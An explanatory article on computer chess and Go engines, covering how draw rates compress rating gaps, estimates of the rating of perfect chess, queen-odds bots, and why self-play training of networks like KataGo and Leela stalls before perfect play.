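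Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, searches the same way as AlphaZero. In *Efficient Thinking*, Alsakka (2026) measured the returns to this type of search with a much smaller network of 3.45 million parameters. The first 800 simulations per move raised the network's rating by 286 points over its play without search. Four further doublings, up to 12,800 simulations, added 46 to 64 points each, with no obvious slowdown. The individual ratings are uncertain by 76 to 115 points, so a moderate decline in the gains could easily go unnoticed.

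### How draws limit a rating gap

If two engines draw 98% of their games and the stronger one wins the rest, it scores 51%, a lead of only about 7 Elo points. Over 1,000 games, that means 20 wins, no losses and 980 draws. If the engines were equally strong, the chance of one particular engine winning all 20 decisive games would be about one in a million, so the result would leave almost no doubt about which engine is better, despite the tiny rating gap.

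If a fraction d of games are drawn, the stronger side can score at most 1 − d/2 per game on average, so the rating formula limits its lead to 400 · log₁₀((2 − d)/d) points.

| Draw rate | Highest possible score | Largest possible rating gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 191 |
| 70% | 65% | 108 |
| 80% | 60% | 70 |
| 90% | 55% | 35 |
| 95% | 52.5% | 17 |
| 98% | 51% | 7 |

If draws become more common as both sides improve, an extra ply will gain less Elo even when the deeper copy wins the same share of decisive games. This explains much, but not all, of the decline in Fritz's gains. The deeper copy kept losing about 11% of its games while draws replaced wins. If only decisive games were counted, its lead would have been 250 points in the first match and 191 in the last, a drop of 24%, compared with 47% for the ordinary rating gap. Measured from the second match, where both figures were highest,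 the drops are 37% and 50%.

Draws probably also explain why newer versions of Stockfish seem to improve less at longer time controls. The Computer Chess Index (2026) puts Stockfish 18 ahead of Stockfish 12 by 227 points at its short time control, 139 at its long one and 135 at its very long one. The gain does not always shrink with more time, however. In the Stockfish project's tests, version 8 gained 96 points over version 7 in ten-second games and 100 in one-minute games, and version 9 gained 58 and 69 over version 8.

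### The same two engines, with different openings

Engine testers get around the problem by starting games from positions in which one side already has a clear advantage, close to the boundary between a draw and a win. The engines play each position twice, swapping sides. If the stronger engine wins with the better side and draws with the worse side, it scores 1½ out of 2. Doing this in every pair would give it a score of 75% and a lead of 191 Elo points, even if the same two engines drew every game from balanced openings.

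The opening advantage has to be the right size. If it is too small, both games end in draws, and if it is too large, each engine wins once. In a rating list that Pohl compiled from unbalanced openings, 38.9% of 60,000 game pairs were tied. Half of the tied pairs had two draws, and the other half had one win for each engine.

The Stockfish project has tested the effect by playing Stockfish 17 against Stockfish 14 from two sets of openings. In one-minute games (with a small increment), Stockfish 17 led by 164 Elo points from unbalanced openings and by 72 from ordinary ones. From the ordinary openings, it won 13,475 pairs of games, lost 131 and tied 22,234. It won about a hundred pairs for each one it lost, yet its expected score was only 60%.

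The project also rates engines on a scale that depends much less on the openings. If n₂ is the number of pairs in which an engine scores 2 points, n₁.₅ the number in which it scores 1½, and so on, the gap is

100 · log₁₀((2n₂ + n₁.₅) / (2n₀ + n₀.₅)).

Pairs of games that end level don't count on this scale. A lead of 100 points means winning ten pairs for every one lost, where a pair counts double if one side wins both games. Stockfish 17 leads by 221 points from the unbalanced openings and 205 from the ordinary ones. These points are not Elo points, so the two can't be compared directly.

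In further matches, the project gave Stockfish 14 more time and left Stockfish 17's time unchanged. The next table shows what Stockfish 14 gained from each doubling of its time, calculated from those results. Stockfish 17 had ten seconds per game in the first two rows and one minute in the others.

| Stockfish 14's time per game | Elo per doubling, unbalanced openings | Elo per doubling, ordinary openings | Pair scale, unbalanced openings | Pair scale, ordinary openings |
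|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 40 seconds | 62 | 49 | 72 | 66 |
| 40 to 80 seconds | 59 | 26 | 57 | 61 |
| 1 to 4 minutes | 38 | 26 | 61 | 52 |
| 4 to 8 minutes | 42 | 12 | 48 | 53 |

Returns to search diminish, but much more slowly than Elo from ordinary openings suggests. With those openings, doubling the time adds 49 Elo points at the top of the column and only 12 at the bottom, as if extra time had almost stopped helping. On the pair scale, the gain in the same games falls from 66 to 53.

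Testers can also express the gap between two engines as the amount of extra time the weaker one needs to match the stronger one. This measure doesn't depend on the definition of Elo. The project estimates that Stockfish 14 needs about six times as much time as Stockfish 17 in ten-second games and 16 times as much in one-minute games, though the second figure is extrapolated from matches in which Stockfish 14 had at most eight times as much. By this measure, the gap is larger in the one-minute games, although the Elo gap from ordinary openings is smaller there.

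The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the best-known engine tournament, also uses openings that favour one side. Rebel13.nl gives a draw rate of 89% for the finals of seasons 10 to 14, around 2018, which limits the winner's score to 55.5%. In the season 22 final, according to the encyclopedia article *Stockfish (chess)*, Stockfish beat Komodo Dragon 59.5–40.5 without losing a pair of games. That score means at most 81% of the games were draws. It also means Stockfish won at most 19 of the 50 pairs, so at least 31 were tied. The score is equivalent to a lead of 67 Elo points. Stockfish then beat Leela in three successive finals, by 58.5–41.5, 58–42 and 52–48.

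### Draw rates between the strongest players

In rebel13.nl's collection of games, human players rated above 2,700 draw about half the time. Among engines, the draw rate rises with strength and thinking time. At a fast time control, it was 44% for engines rated above 2,800 and 67% for those above 3,400. At a time control ten times slower, engines above 3,400 drew 85% of their games, though the sample was only 203 games.

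These figures come from engines of around 2018. According to the Stockfish FAQ, the draw rate now approaches 100% when top engines of similar strength start from balanced positions, especially with longer thinking times and fast hardware. A participant in *ELO rating*, a discussion on the chess site Lichess, wrote that the Stockfish project stopped using balanced openings in its regression tests when it released version 16 in June 2023, because decisive games had become too rare to justify the computing time.

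Correspondence chess allows even deeper search, because players have days for each move and may use engines. Another participant in *ELO rating* counted 126 draws and no wins in the 33rd world championship of the International Correspondence Chess Federation, which began in 2022. The federation's 2024 Candidates tournament had produced 136 draws and one win, decided by a move outside the engine's top five suggestions.

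Fast games from openings chosen for testing still end in a draw much less often. The post *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List* reports a 27,000-game test in which Stockfish 18 drew 62% of its games against nine other leading engines, won 33% and lost 5%.

### Whether near-universal draws mean near-perfect play

Engines that almost always draw are not necessarily almost perfect, even though draw rates have risen as engines improved. If chess is a draw with best play, perfect players would draw every game, so we would expect the same rise if engines were approaching perfection.

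A draw does not prove that either side played perfectly. One side can make a losing mistake and still draw if the opponent fails to exploit it. Two copies of an engine are especially likely to miss the same things, and correspondence players who consult similar engines may also share blind spots. A high draw rate between equals therefore shows that neither side often makes mistakes the other can exploit, but it is weak evidence of how either would do against a much stronger opponent.

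Stockfish 9 was among the leading engines when TCEC finals had an 89% draw rate. The Computer Chess Index now puts it 268 points behind Stockfish 18 at the very long time control, which implies that Stockfish 18 would score about 82% against it. The comparison is loose, since TCEC uses much faster hardware and the choice of openings affects the size of the gap, but the draws between engines of that generation still did not mean there was little left to improve. Stockfish 14 was also well short of perfect at one minute per game, losing at least 20% of its games to Stockfish 17 from ordinary openings.

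The better argument for near-perfection is that a much stronger opponent, or much more thinking time, can fail to produce wins. H. G. Muller, a chess programmer quoted in *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, suggests that an engine that plays well enough may be able to draw against any opponent. Stockfish 14's results fit this idea. Its losses from ordinary openings fell from at least 20% to roughly 3% when it had eight minutes to Stockfish 17's one. One of the Lichess participants goes further, arguing that today's Stockfish, with three minutes per move on an eight-core processor, would draw most of its games from the normal starting position even against an engine from 10 or 20 years in the future.

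Nobody can run that match, and the existing tests are weaker than they look. Stockfish 14 became harder to beat partly because its opponent had only an eighth of its time. Correspondence games allow far more thought, but both sides benefit from it. A more convincing test would hold one engine's time fixed and keep strengthening its opponent, to see whether the first engine's loss rate from balanced openings settles near zero. Even that result would apply only to positions reached from those openings. An engine could be practically unbeatable from the normal starting position and still play many other positions badly. From unbalanced openings, the same two versions of Stockfish still get very different results, so at least one of them regularly turns a draw into a loss or fails to win a winning position.

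Stockfish is also still improving. Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, gained up to 46 points over version 17 in the project's tests and won four times as many game pairs as it lost. Several people have tried to estimate how much room for improvement remains by extending curves like these until the gain from another doubling reaches zero. *Doubling of time control*, a forum discussion of matches with the engine Komodo, includes one such curve.

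## The rating of perfect chess

In *Perfect play*, a discussion on the computer-chess forum TalkChess, Kai Laskos says he extrapolated a rating of about 4,450 for perfect chess by adding up the diminishing returns he had measured with Komodo. Other estimates of the maximum range from about 3,200 to 40,000. For comparison, the highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, and the best engines are rated around 3,600.

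The total depends heavily on how fast the gains shrink. Suppose the next doubling of thinking time is worth 50 points and each later one is worth 90% of the one before. All future doublings would then add 50/(1 − 0.9) = 500 points. If the ratio is 95%, they would add 1,000. The sixth doubling would be worth 30 points in the first case and 39 in the second, and telling those apart would take thousands of games. Under the "no limit" pattern from the first section, the total would be infinite.

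### Extending draw rates and search depth

Rutman (2021), in *God's Chess Rating*, plotted the draw rates of humans and engines against their ratings, drew a straight line through them, and extended it. At a rating of 5,237, the line reaches 100%, the draw rate expected of perfect players if chess is a draw. Rutman calls this rating a lower bound because he expects the real curve to bend and approach 100% gradually.

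The figure of 5,237 is a lower bound only if draw rates don't rise faster than the line. A line from a 50% draw rate at 2,750, about the human rate, to 100% at 5,237 passes through 65% at 3,500. That fits fast engine games from around 2018, but slower games and those of today's top engines have much higher draw rates. The estimate therefore depends on which games are included. One contributor to *Perfect play* used only engines whose opponents were rated within 20 points of them and got 4,400. Another, Norm Pollock, warned that related engines inflate the draw rate because they often evaluate positions in the same way.

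Extrapolating from search depth gives a higher figure. In Ferreira's matches, Houdini gained 66.3 points per ply, and he rated the 20-ply version at 2,894. A 40-move game lasts 80 plies, so an 80-ply search could usually see from the first move to the end. Adding 66.3 points for each of the 60 additional plies gives 2,894 + 60 · 66.3 = 6,872.

This estimate assumes that the gain per ply never shrinks, but it did shrink in later matches. If the gains kept falling as they did between the fifteenth and twenty-first plies in Schröder's matches with Stockfish 9, all further plies would add only about 180 points. Even allowing for draws and for differences between engines, the two assumptions give estimates almost 4,000 points apart.

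### Bounds from random play

The rating gap between random and perfect play is finite because a random player has a minute chance of a flawless game, and an estimate of that chance gives a figure for the gap. Suppose the random player has b moves to choose from in each position, only one of them keeps the draw, and the game lasts n moves. It draws with probability 1/bⁿ and scores half of that on average, so the gap is very nearly

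400 · (n log₁₀ b + log₁₀ 2).

Rutman sketches the argument with 20 legal moves per position and 20 moves per game, which gives a gap of about 10,500 points between random and perfect play. The usual figures for chess, which go back to Claude Shannon, are about 35 legal moves and 40 moves per game, which give a gap of 24,800. A random mover was rated 477 in a tournament of deliberately odd chess programs. Adding the larger gap to that rating would put perfect play at about 25,300.

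Most of that gap comes from absurd moves. A tighter version uses a player that avoids obvious blunders and picks at random among three sensible moves, which reduces the gap to 7,750. Carlsen, whose peak rating was 2,882, is almost certainly stronger than such a player, so the rating of perfect play is at most about 10,600.

Human games typically last 40 moves, but the average was 64 in about 4 million games that computers played on one chess server between 2000 and 2007. The table shows how these estimates and the one from search depth change with the longer games.

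| Basis of the estimate | Rating of perfect play, 40-move games | Rating of perfect play, 64-move games |
|---|---|---|
| Random player, rated 477 | 25,300 | 40,100 |
| Player choosing among three sensible moves, rated at most 2,882 | 10,600 | 15,200 |
| 66.3 points for every ply of search | 6,900 | 10,100 |

Each extra move adds 618 points in the first row, 191 in the second and 133 in the third, so the results depend mainly on the assumed length of a game. A perfect player trying to win could also prolong the game far beyond the average length, so even the first row is not a strict upper limit.

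Assuming only one drawing move per position is cautious, because most positions have several, which makes the true gap smaller. Whether chess is a draw matters little. If one side has a forced win, the random player scores a full point for a perfect game instead of half a point, but only when it has the winning side. The assumption of three sensible moves is more doubtful, because the player has no chance of a draw in a game where the only saving move is a queen sacrifice it never considers. The rating formula is also untested at rating gaps this large, where the random player would draw about one game in 6 × 10⁶¹.

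### Estimates between 3,200 and 4,000

Much lower figures come from studying the mistakes in human games. Regan (2012), in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, had the engine Rybka 3 judge the moves of players with known ratings. Regan, a computer scientist who also tests games for signs of cheating, fitted the line

rating = 3,571 − 15,413 · e,

where e is the average loss per move in pawns, as the engine sees it. (An error counts for less when one side is already well ahead.) Players rated 2,700 lose about 0.057 per move. With no errors, the formula gives 3,571, almost 900 points above the strongest players in the fit.

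In *When Data Serves Turkey* (2016), Regan repeated the estimate with Stockfish 7, Komodo 10 and nearly three million positions. The estimated rating of perfect play was about 3,400 with the adjustment for positions where one side is ahead and no more than 3,200 without it, which is below the published ratings of both engines. Both versions fitted the data almost perfectly, so the fit gave no basis for choosing between them.

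Readers objected that a player with zero error merely agrees with the engine, so the line should lead to the engine's own rating. Regan accepted that the estimate is for perfect play "as judged by the engine", but he also reported that stronger engines and deeper searches had generally lowered it, whereas the objection implies they should raise it. The share of moves that match the engine's first choice suggested a rating of more than 4,000. In his University at Buffalo seminar notes, *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), Regan warns against using this data alone for any rating above 3,100, which is about the strength of the searches used to judge the moves.

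Regan also argues from draws. If a 2,800 player such as Vladimir Kramnik could draw one game in fifty against a perfect opponent, he would score 1%, and the formula would put the opponent 798 points above him, at just under 3,600. The one-in-fifty rate is a guess, and a rate of one in 500 would put the opponent at 4,000.

*Truth From Zero?* (2017) applies the same reasoning to engines. Regan assumed that a slightly randomized Stockfish 8 would score at least 10–15% against any opponent. The randomness prevents an opponent from preparing a game that it knows the engine will lose. Stockfish's rating in the TCEC was then 3,226, so the maximum would be between 3,530 and 3,610. (He equates this with drawing two or three games in 20, but a draw counts half a point, so it takes four to six.)

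Eight years later, engines have gained most of that margin. By the previous section's figures, Stockfish 18 is roughly 330 points above Stockfish 8, so the older engine would score about 13% against it. This is only a rough check because those figures combine different time controls and openings, but a further gain of 50 or 60 points would take the score below 10%.

In the 2025 notes, Regan makes a stronger assumption about a stronger engine. He calls a strategy "top-class" if it scores at least 25% on average against every possible opponent, and he considers it plausible that the best engines qualify when they have enough time and a little randomness. A 25% score corresponds to a gap of 191 rating points, so if he is right, no player could have a rating above the 3,800s. In principle, a single opponent that averaged more than 75% would refute the assumption, but testing can't confirm it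 because it covers all possible opponents.

Quisinsky, in *Max. possible Elo with an balanced book, error-bar ... some logical things!*, reaches a similar figure from his own engine tests. He gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 3,575 and an average score of 83.5% against its opponents. He estimates that perfect play could raise the score only to about 92.5%, because some balanced openings are so easy to hold that much weaker engines draw them. He derives a maximum rating of about 3,775 from this, but the rating formula gives a gain of 155 points for that change in score, which would put the maximum at 3,730.

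In *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, Friedel (2026), a co-founder of the chess company ChessBase, puts the limit at about 4,000. He reasons that chess is a draw and that a strong enough player can draw any game, so no opponent can gain rating points by beating it. This supports the existence of a limit, but he doesn't calculate where it is, and much of the article consists of ChatGPT's answers to his questions. One reader replied that around 2010 he had calculated a limit of 3,800 from draw rates, and that 3,700 now seemed closer.

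Several of these estimates start from a current engine and add a guess about how often it could draw against perfect play. They have risen as the engines improved. They also use different rating lists, which matters because in 2017 the TCEC list rated the leading engines around 200 points lower than the CCRL list did.

### Two kinds of perfect player

All these estimates treat perfect play as one way of playing, but many different players would qualify as perfect. A table that gives the correct result of every chess position would not give a player any reason to prefer one drawing move over another.

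Suppose a perfect player chooses at random among the moves that preserve the theoretical result. If chess is a draw, nearly all first moves probably preserve it, so the player would be as likely to push a rook's pawn as a central pawn. It would drift into passive positions, then find the drawing move whenever only one was left. It could never lose, but a strong engine would have little trouble drawing against it.

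A perfect player's rating would mostly reflect its opponents' ratings. If it drew every game against engines rated 3,500, its rating would be 3,500. If it played only engines rated 3,000, won 10% of the games and drew the rest, it would score 55% and its rating would be 3,035. Uri Blass, a longtime contributor to TalkChess, raises this objection in *Perfect play*. Laskos answered that the problem could be solved by defining the perfect player as a table that sets no traps and testing it against engines of many different strengths. He expected it to rate close to the extrapolated 4,400. But such a table would do nothing to make drawn positions difficult for its opponents, so it might well rate below Stockfish.

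Another player could use the same table to rule out mistakes, then let Stockfish choose among the remaining moves. This player would also be perfect and would keep pressure on its opponents. A player that knew its opponents' weaknesses could choose the drawing move they were most likely to answer badly.

The highest rating might belong to a player that makes mistakes on purpose. In the discussion that Quisinsky started, H. G. Muller points out that a player willing to risk punishment for an unsound trap could win more games against weak engines than a perfect player. Peter Gerdes gives an extreme example in a comment on *Truth From Zero?*, where he says that someone with an exact copy of a predictable opponent could simulate its games in advance and pick one that it loses.

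In a small experiment from the same forum discussion, versions of Stockfish played copies of themselves that could search fewer positions. Stockfish 10 took more points from its weakened copies than Stockfish 11 took from its own, yet Stockfish 11 won when the two met with equal search, so beating weaker players and beating one's closest rival are partly separate skills.

### Playing without a queen

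Odds games, in which the stronger side starts without one or more pieces, show how much this can matter. LeelaQueenOdds is a version of Leela that starts without its queen and plays humans on the chess site Lichess. Its starting position is surely lost against correct play. According to *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, another TalkChess discussion, its developers optimized it against a bot that imitates a human master, and optimized the bots for smaller odds against a simulated grandmaster.

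In spring 2025, one of the people behind the project estimated that players with an international rating of about 2,350, stronger than almost all club players, scored roughly 50% against LeelaQueenOdds in blitz, where each side has only a few minutes. LeelaQueenOdds also won a blitz match against Jaan Ehlvest, a grandmaster once ranked among the world's top five. Some humans have learned to beat it, and one titled player won nine games in a row. *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* reports that LeelaQueenOdds played 698,000 of the first million games played by the project's odds bots.

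With smaller odds, it can beat stronger players. *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* gives an expected strength of 2,300 to 2,500 on the international scale for the bot that starts without a rook, in rapid games, which allow more time than blitz. The knight-odds version won 19 games, drew 3 and lost 2 against the grandmaster Alex Lenderman. The choice of missing pieces also matters. Leela Chess Zero (2026) describes a test in which Kacper Drozdowski, an international master with a Lichess blitz rating above 2,900, convincingly beat the bot that gives up two knights but had not managed to do so against the one that gives up a queen for a knight.

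Stockfish beats Leela in normal games, but strong humans who struggle against LeelaQueenOdds can easily beat Stockfish when it starts without its queen. Stockfish's search assumes that the opponent will find the best replies. In a hopeless position, every line therefore evaluates as lost, which gives little basis for choosing the lines where a human is most likely to go wrong, as LeelaQueenOdds learned to do.

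A strict definition of perfect play would not help establish the rating of perfect chess. In a lost position, no move can worsen the theoretical result, so every legal move counts as perfect. A perfect player that chose among these moves at random would lose to a beginner.

Odds games are weaker evidence about play from the normal starting position, where neither side is lost and the opponent may be another engine. But they show that the ranking of two players can depend on their opponents and on the position the game starts from.

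### What a maximum rating would measure

A single rating for perfect chess can have a clear meaning if someone specifies the perfect player, its opponents, the openings and the time limit. Quisinsky's figure of 3,775 comes close to meeting these conditions. It applies to balanced openings and the engines on his list, and it amounts to a prediction of how many points those engines could score against the best possible opponent. If Stockfish 18's successors scored well above 92.5% against the same engines from the same openings, the prediction would be wrong.

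The rating of perfect chess cannot be used to measure how much engines have left to learn. *How strong are computer chess players* (2019) describes a hypothetical match in which a perfect player wins 12 games, loses none and draws 123,765. The rating gap would be about 0.03 points, even though the other player is imperfect. Less balanced openings could make the gap much larger. A gap of 200 or 400 points also cannot be converted into an amount of compute, because the rating gain from each further doubling of compute is unknown.

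### The last point in Go

Go is scored in points, which led some players to look for a firmer bound. White receives extra points, called komi, for moving second. *"Indefinite improvement" for AlphaZero-like engines*, a 2020 discussion on the Go forum Life in 19x19, assumes a komi at which two perfect players always tie. A player who ties half of its games against a perfect opponent and loses the other half by one point then scores 25%, which puts it about 200 rating points below perfection. On average, it gives up half a point per game.

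The contributor moha then assumes that each further drop of 200 rating points means losing at least another half point on the board. One point on the board is therefore worth at most 400 rating points, and a full rank in Go, about 14 points, is worth at most 5,600. Another contributor, gennan, applied this to Leela Zero, an open-source Go program rated 16,000 above random play. If it was one rank short of perfect, perfect play would be rated at most 21,600 above random play. But Leela Zero's rating came from self-play, and moha cautioned that such a rating could keep climbing after the program had stopped improving.

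The contributor lightvector replied that the same reasoning would limit chess to 800 points, because a chess result can improve by only two steps, from loss to draw and from draw to win. The gap between a casual player at 1,400 and the best humans is already much larger. In chess, small advantages that don't change the theoretical result make a losing mistake more likely later, and players of many strengths can compete over the same half point. Go could have advantages smaller than one point that build up in the same way.

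In *"Indefinite improvement" for AlphaZero-like engines*, lightvector models four Go players who lose an average of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 points per game through tiny inaccuracies, with little variation between games. The komi includes a half point, so ties are impossible, and the opening position is almost exactly balanced. The player who loses fewer points therefore nearly always wins by half a point. In this model, each player beats the next in about 98% of games, a gap of around 700 rating points. The four players would span more than 2,000 rating points, although the weakest loses less than half a point per game.

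Moha answered that a proper rating requires a wide range of opponents. Against players who make larger and less regular mistakes, the four would score almost the same, so their ratings would be close together. He also doubted that players with such small errors would be so consistent. Hyperpape, another contributor, extended the opposing argument by imagining a chain of players that differ only in where they make a single losing move. Each loses to the next, and 200 of them would span 80,000 points. Moha's reply also applies to these players, because they would perform almost identically against anyone else.

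Both sides are partly right about ratings, but the bound remains unproven because it rests on a weak assumption, that every further 200 rating points require an improvement of at least half a point on the board. If a player loses a fraction p of its games against a perfect opponent by one point each and ties the rest, the rating gap is 400 · log₁₀((1 + p)/(1 − p)). The gap is 191 points when p is 0.5 and 512 when p is 0.9, and it grows without limit as p approaches 1, even though the player never loses by more than one point. Lightvector suggested studying boards from 7×7 to 11×11, where programs might come close enough to perfect play to show how many rating points the last point on the board is worth.

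### Games with a known result

Researchers have already solved some games. In 1988, James Allen and Victor Allis independently showed that the first player can always win at Connect Four. Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta proved in 2007 that checkers is a draw, and Hiroki Takizawa announced the same result for Othello in 2023. The checkers and Othello results establish the value of the opening position and a way to secure it, but not the value of every position in the game.

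Most top-level checkers games were draws long before the proof. In 1992, the human champion Marion Tinsley played a 39-game match against Chinook, a program by Schaeffer's team. Tinsley won four games, Chinook won two, and the other 33 were draws. An 85% draw rate still left room for decisive mistakes, and a high draw rate in chess probably does too.

Draw rates can't be used to estimate the rating of perfect play unless the result of perfect play is known. In Connect Four, the first player wins every game between perfect players, so the draw rate falls to zero. Hex has no draws, so its draw rate is uninformative at every level. Rutman's method would therefore fail for chess if White or Black turned out to have a forced win.

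Neumann and Gros instead used a solver to measure perfect play directly, so they could tell that their Connect Four curve was flattening because of the game and not because training had stalled. Even with a solver, the definition of perfect play doesn't always determine a single move. When the solver moves second from the opening position, every reply loses against best play, so it needs another rule, such as delaying the loss, to choose a move.

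The endgame tables allow a similar check in chess. Some of the wins in them take more than 500 moves, and Regan notes that current programs would miss many of the moves without the tables. He proposed testing AlphaZero on such positions and counting how often it found the correct result. The test would measure AlphaZero's error rate against known answers, without an opponent or a rating.

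## Why a learner stops improving before perfect play

A learner can stop improving while it is still far from perfect play. The network may be too small, or its settings may be wrong. Some important positions may come up too rarely in training, or the game may depend on a rule that networks learn badly. In games with draws, the results may carry too little information. The rating curve can look much the same in all these cases, so finding the cause takes other evidence.

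### Network size and training settings

A network with a fixed number of parameters can store only a limited amount about a game. Near that limit, an update that improves its judgement of some positions makes it worse on others. The long public training runs show that larger networks help, but also that a run can stall for reasons unrelated to size.

KataGo, an open-source Go program, has the most detailed records. Its third run covered 157 days of training between December 2019 and June 2020, mostly on about 46 graphics processors. The developers started with a network of 6 residual blocks, worked up to 20, and moved to larger networks after day 38, but they kept training the 20-block network on the new games. The published ratings are for play at 1,200 simulations per move.

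| Day of training | 20-block network | 40-block network | Lead of the larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 1,346 | 1,406 | 60 |
| 78 | 1,455 | 1,554 | 99 |
| 117 | 1,529 | 1,687 | 158 |
| 145 | 1,539 | 1,690 | 151 |
| 157 | 1,645 | 1,919 | 274 |

The lead grew although both networks trained on the same pool of games, which suggests that the smaller one could not make full use of them. But the 40-block network takes about twice as much compute per evaluation. Doubling the speed adds an estimated 150 to 250 points, according to the website of KataGo's current run. With equal thinking time, the lead on day 117 would therefore have been close to zero or negative, and the final lead would have been about 25 to 125 points.

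From day 117 to day 145, the 40-block network gained 3 points from about 1,300 processor-days of work and seemed to have reached its limit. The developers then cut the learning rate by a factor of 3.5, and later by another factor of 2, and the network gained 229 points in less than twelve days. They had also been experimenting with outside data since day 117, but they attribute the jump to the learning rate.

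Each update is based on a small sample of positions, so part of it is noise. When updates are large, this noise keeps moving the parameters away from a good setting. Smaller updates let the parameters settle, but the gain is mostly one-time and later learning is slower, so developers tend to wait until late in a run to cut the update size. Leela Chess Zero's developers expected little from one more cut in their test40 run, according to their post *What's going on with training!* (2019).

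Leela's developers ended test40 that July, according to Chess for All Ages' *Leela Evolution* (2020). The next major run, test60, started over with a larger network. Lichess' *Learn with Leela!* gives an early version a Lichess rating of around 1,700 to 1,800, far below what test40 had reached. Restarting loses months of progress, whereas KataGo's developers enlarged its network within a single run.

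Leela Zero, a public attempt to reproduce AlphaGo Zero, also raised its network size in steps, from a single layer in November 2017 to 40 blocks by the time it closed in February 2021. KataGo's developers guess, very roughly, that one of Leela Zero's late networks would rate between 1,250 and 1,450 on the scale in the table. KataGo's 20-block network was above that range by day 78, so the training method can matter more than size. Part of KataGo's advantage came from inputs and training targets specific to Go.

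KataGo's public run has produced 106 million games since November 2020. It switched to a 60-block network in January 2022. In 2023 it moved to a new design that was about as strong but faster, and in 2024 to a larger version of that design. In August 2026 it began moving to transformers, the type of network that language models use, and a transformer is now its highest-rated network. The developers reported in September that training problems were probably still holding the transformers back.

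Self-play games often contain more to learn than the network playing them has learned. In March 2026, KataGo added a strong network that a contributor had trained mostly on its existing public games, using a new optimizer, the procedure that turns errors into parameter changes. In chess, Leela Chess Zero's *Networks and Runs* reports that volunteers who retrain on the games of an official run usually get stronger networks than the run did. Retraining takes less time because it skips generating the games, which is what makes a run last up to half a year.

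Other stalls came from settings or faults. In the exploration bonus described in the first section, the constant k controls how readily the search tries neglected moves. DeepMind's original paper did not give a value for k. Leela Chess Zero's developers decided that k had been too low in their test10 run, and that the value of 5.0 in test20 had never really worked.

A participant in *Lczero stalled in progress?*, a TalkChess discussion, described a position in which White can simply capture the queen. Four successive networks gave that move probabilities of 91.7%, 17.8%, 14.4% and 0.8%. The program still found the capture when given the position without the preceding moves, so the fault involved the game history. Removing such a fault may mean discarding every network trained since it appeared.

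### Common positions come first

Training draws on the positions that occur in self-play, and some occur far more often than others. Neumann and Gros counted the positions in games played by their AlphaZero programs. The frequency of the nth most common position was proportional to 1/n^α, a pattern known as Zipf's law, with α between about 0.8 and 1.0 in Connect Four and Pentago.

The pattern arises from the way games branch. Suppose both players choose at random between two moves at every turn, and no position can arise in two ways. The opening position then occurs in every game, each of the two positions after one move in half the games, and each of the 2^t positions after t moves in 1/2^t of the games. If all positions are ranked from most to least frequent, those after t moves have ranks 2^t to 2^(t+1) − 1. Frequency multiplied by rank therefore stays between 1 and 2, which is Zipf's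 law with α = 1, apart from small steps. Real rules and learned strategies smooth out the steps.

Such a distribution produces diminishing returns. If α is 1 and there are a million distinct positions, the 1,000 most common make up 52% of the positions that occur in play. The next 1,000 add 4.8 percentage points. Gaining another 4.8 points takes 2,000 more positions, and gaining 4.8 again after that takes 4,000 more. A network that learned positions strictly in order of frequency would need to double the number it had learned for each equal gain in coverage.

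Neumann and Gros tested a version of this idea that Eric Michaud and colleagues had proposed for language models. In the comparison with a Connect Four solver from the first section, the networks' value estimates had larger errors for rarer positions. Difficulty cannot explain this, because rarer positions tend to come late in the game, when the solver needs exponentially less time to solve them. But the errors rose smoothly, while the theory predicts a sharp boundary between what a network has and has not learned.

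Neumann and Gros also varied how randomly the trained programs chose their moves. Less randomness made the tail of the frequency distribution of positions steeper and changed the exponent that relates strength to network size, although the chance of choosing an optimal move stayed constant over the range they tested. The distribution of positions therefore seems to affect how much a larger network helps, but they do not have a theory that derives the Elo curve from that distribution.

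In Oware and checkers, larger networks eventually played worse. Players remove pieces from the board in both games, so many different games end in the same few positions. For example, there are only 992 ways to place two opposing kings on a checkers board. In Oware, endings make up more than 80% of the positions beyond about the 164th most common.

The large Oware networks evaluated those endings more accurately than smaller networks did, but openings less accurately. Accuracy in openings matters more, because a short search can often solve an ending without the network. In the largest network, the error on early positions fell, levelled off, and then rose towards the end of training, while the error on endings kept falling throughout.

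Neumann and Gros suggest that changing training targets may be the cause. As a program improves, the typical result from an opening position changes, so the network has to relearn it, while the result from a nearly finished game stays the same. Earlier research found that changing targets can leave some of a network's units permanently inactive, so a large network might keep its accuracy on the many endings and lose it on the few openings. This explanation is still a hypothesis, and the evidence from checkers is less clear. The loss measurements also exclude positions that occurred only once, which make up most of the positions in training.

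Removing late positions from the training data did not fix the problem in Oware, though different training settings did produce stronger programs. Another option is to change how often each position appears in training. Neumann and Gros cite an experiment in which Anian Ruoss and colleagues trained chess networks on positions from human games. The networks solved more puzzles when training sampled every distinct position equally often than when it sampled positions as often as they occurred in those games.

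Training more on rare positions may reduce accuracy on the positions that then get less training. KataGo's *Extra Networks* offers a network that was trained further only on the small 9×9 board, with a warning that it "will have forgotten" how to evaluate other sizes. For a program that must play from the normal opening, better judgement of rare positions may not make up for weaker opening play.

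### Nim and the parity problem

Extra practice may not help if the network cannot find the rule that decides a game. Zhou and Riis studied this in *Impartial Games* (2022) using Nim, in which players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The journal *Machine Learning* published the study in 2026, and Ars Technica covered it that March in *Figuring out why AIs get flummoxed by some games*.

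Nim has a simple perfect strategy. A player writes the size of each heap in binary and counts the ones in each column. The player to move is losing if every column has an even number of ones, and otherwise has a move that makes them all even. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the binary numbers are 0001, 0011, 0101, 0111 and 1001. From left to right, the columns contain one, two, two and five ones. Removing the heap of 9 makes every count even, so it is a winning move.

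The parity of a number is whether it is odd or even. In the simplest form of Nim, each heap has at most one counter, and the player to move wins if the number of counters is odd. Adding or removing one counter reverses the result, so if one heap is hidden and equally likely to be full or empty, the visible heaps give no clue about who will win. In chess, by contrast, seeing most of the board usually helps. Networks learn by gradually strengthening partial clues, which parity doesn't provide. Zhou and Riis also found in earlier work that a modest share of wrong labels can reduce a network's accuracy on parity to chance. Early self-play produces many wrong labels because weak players often lose from winning positions.

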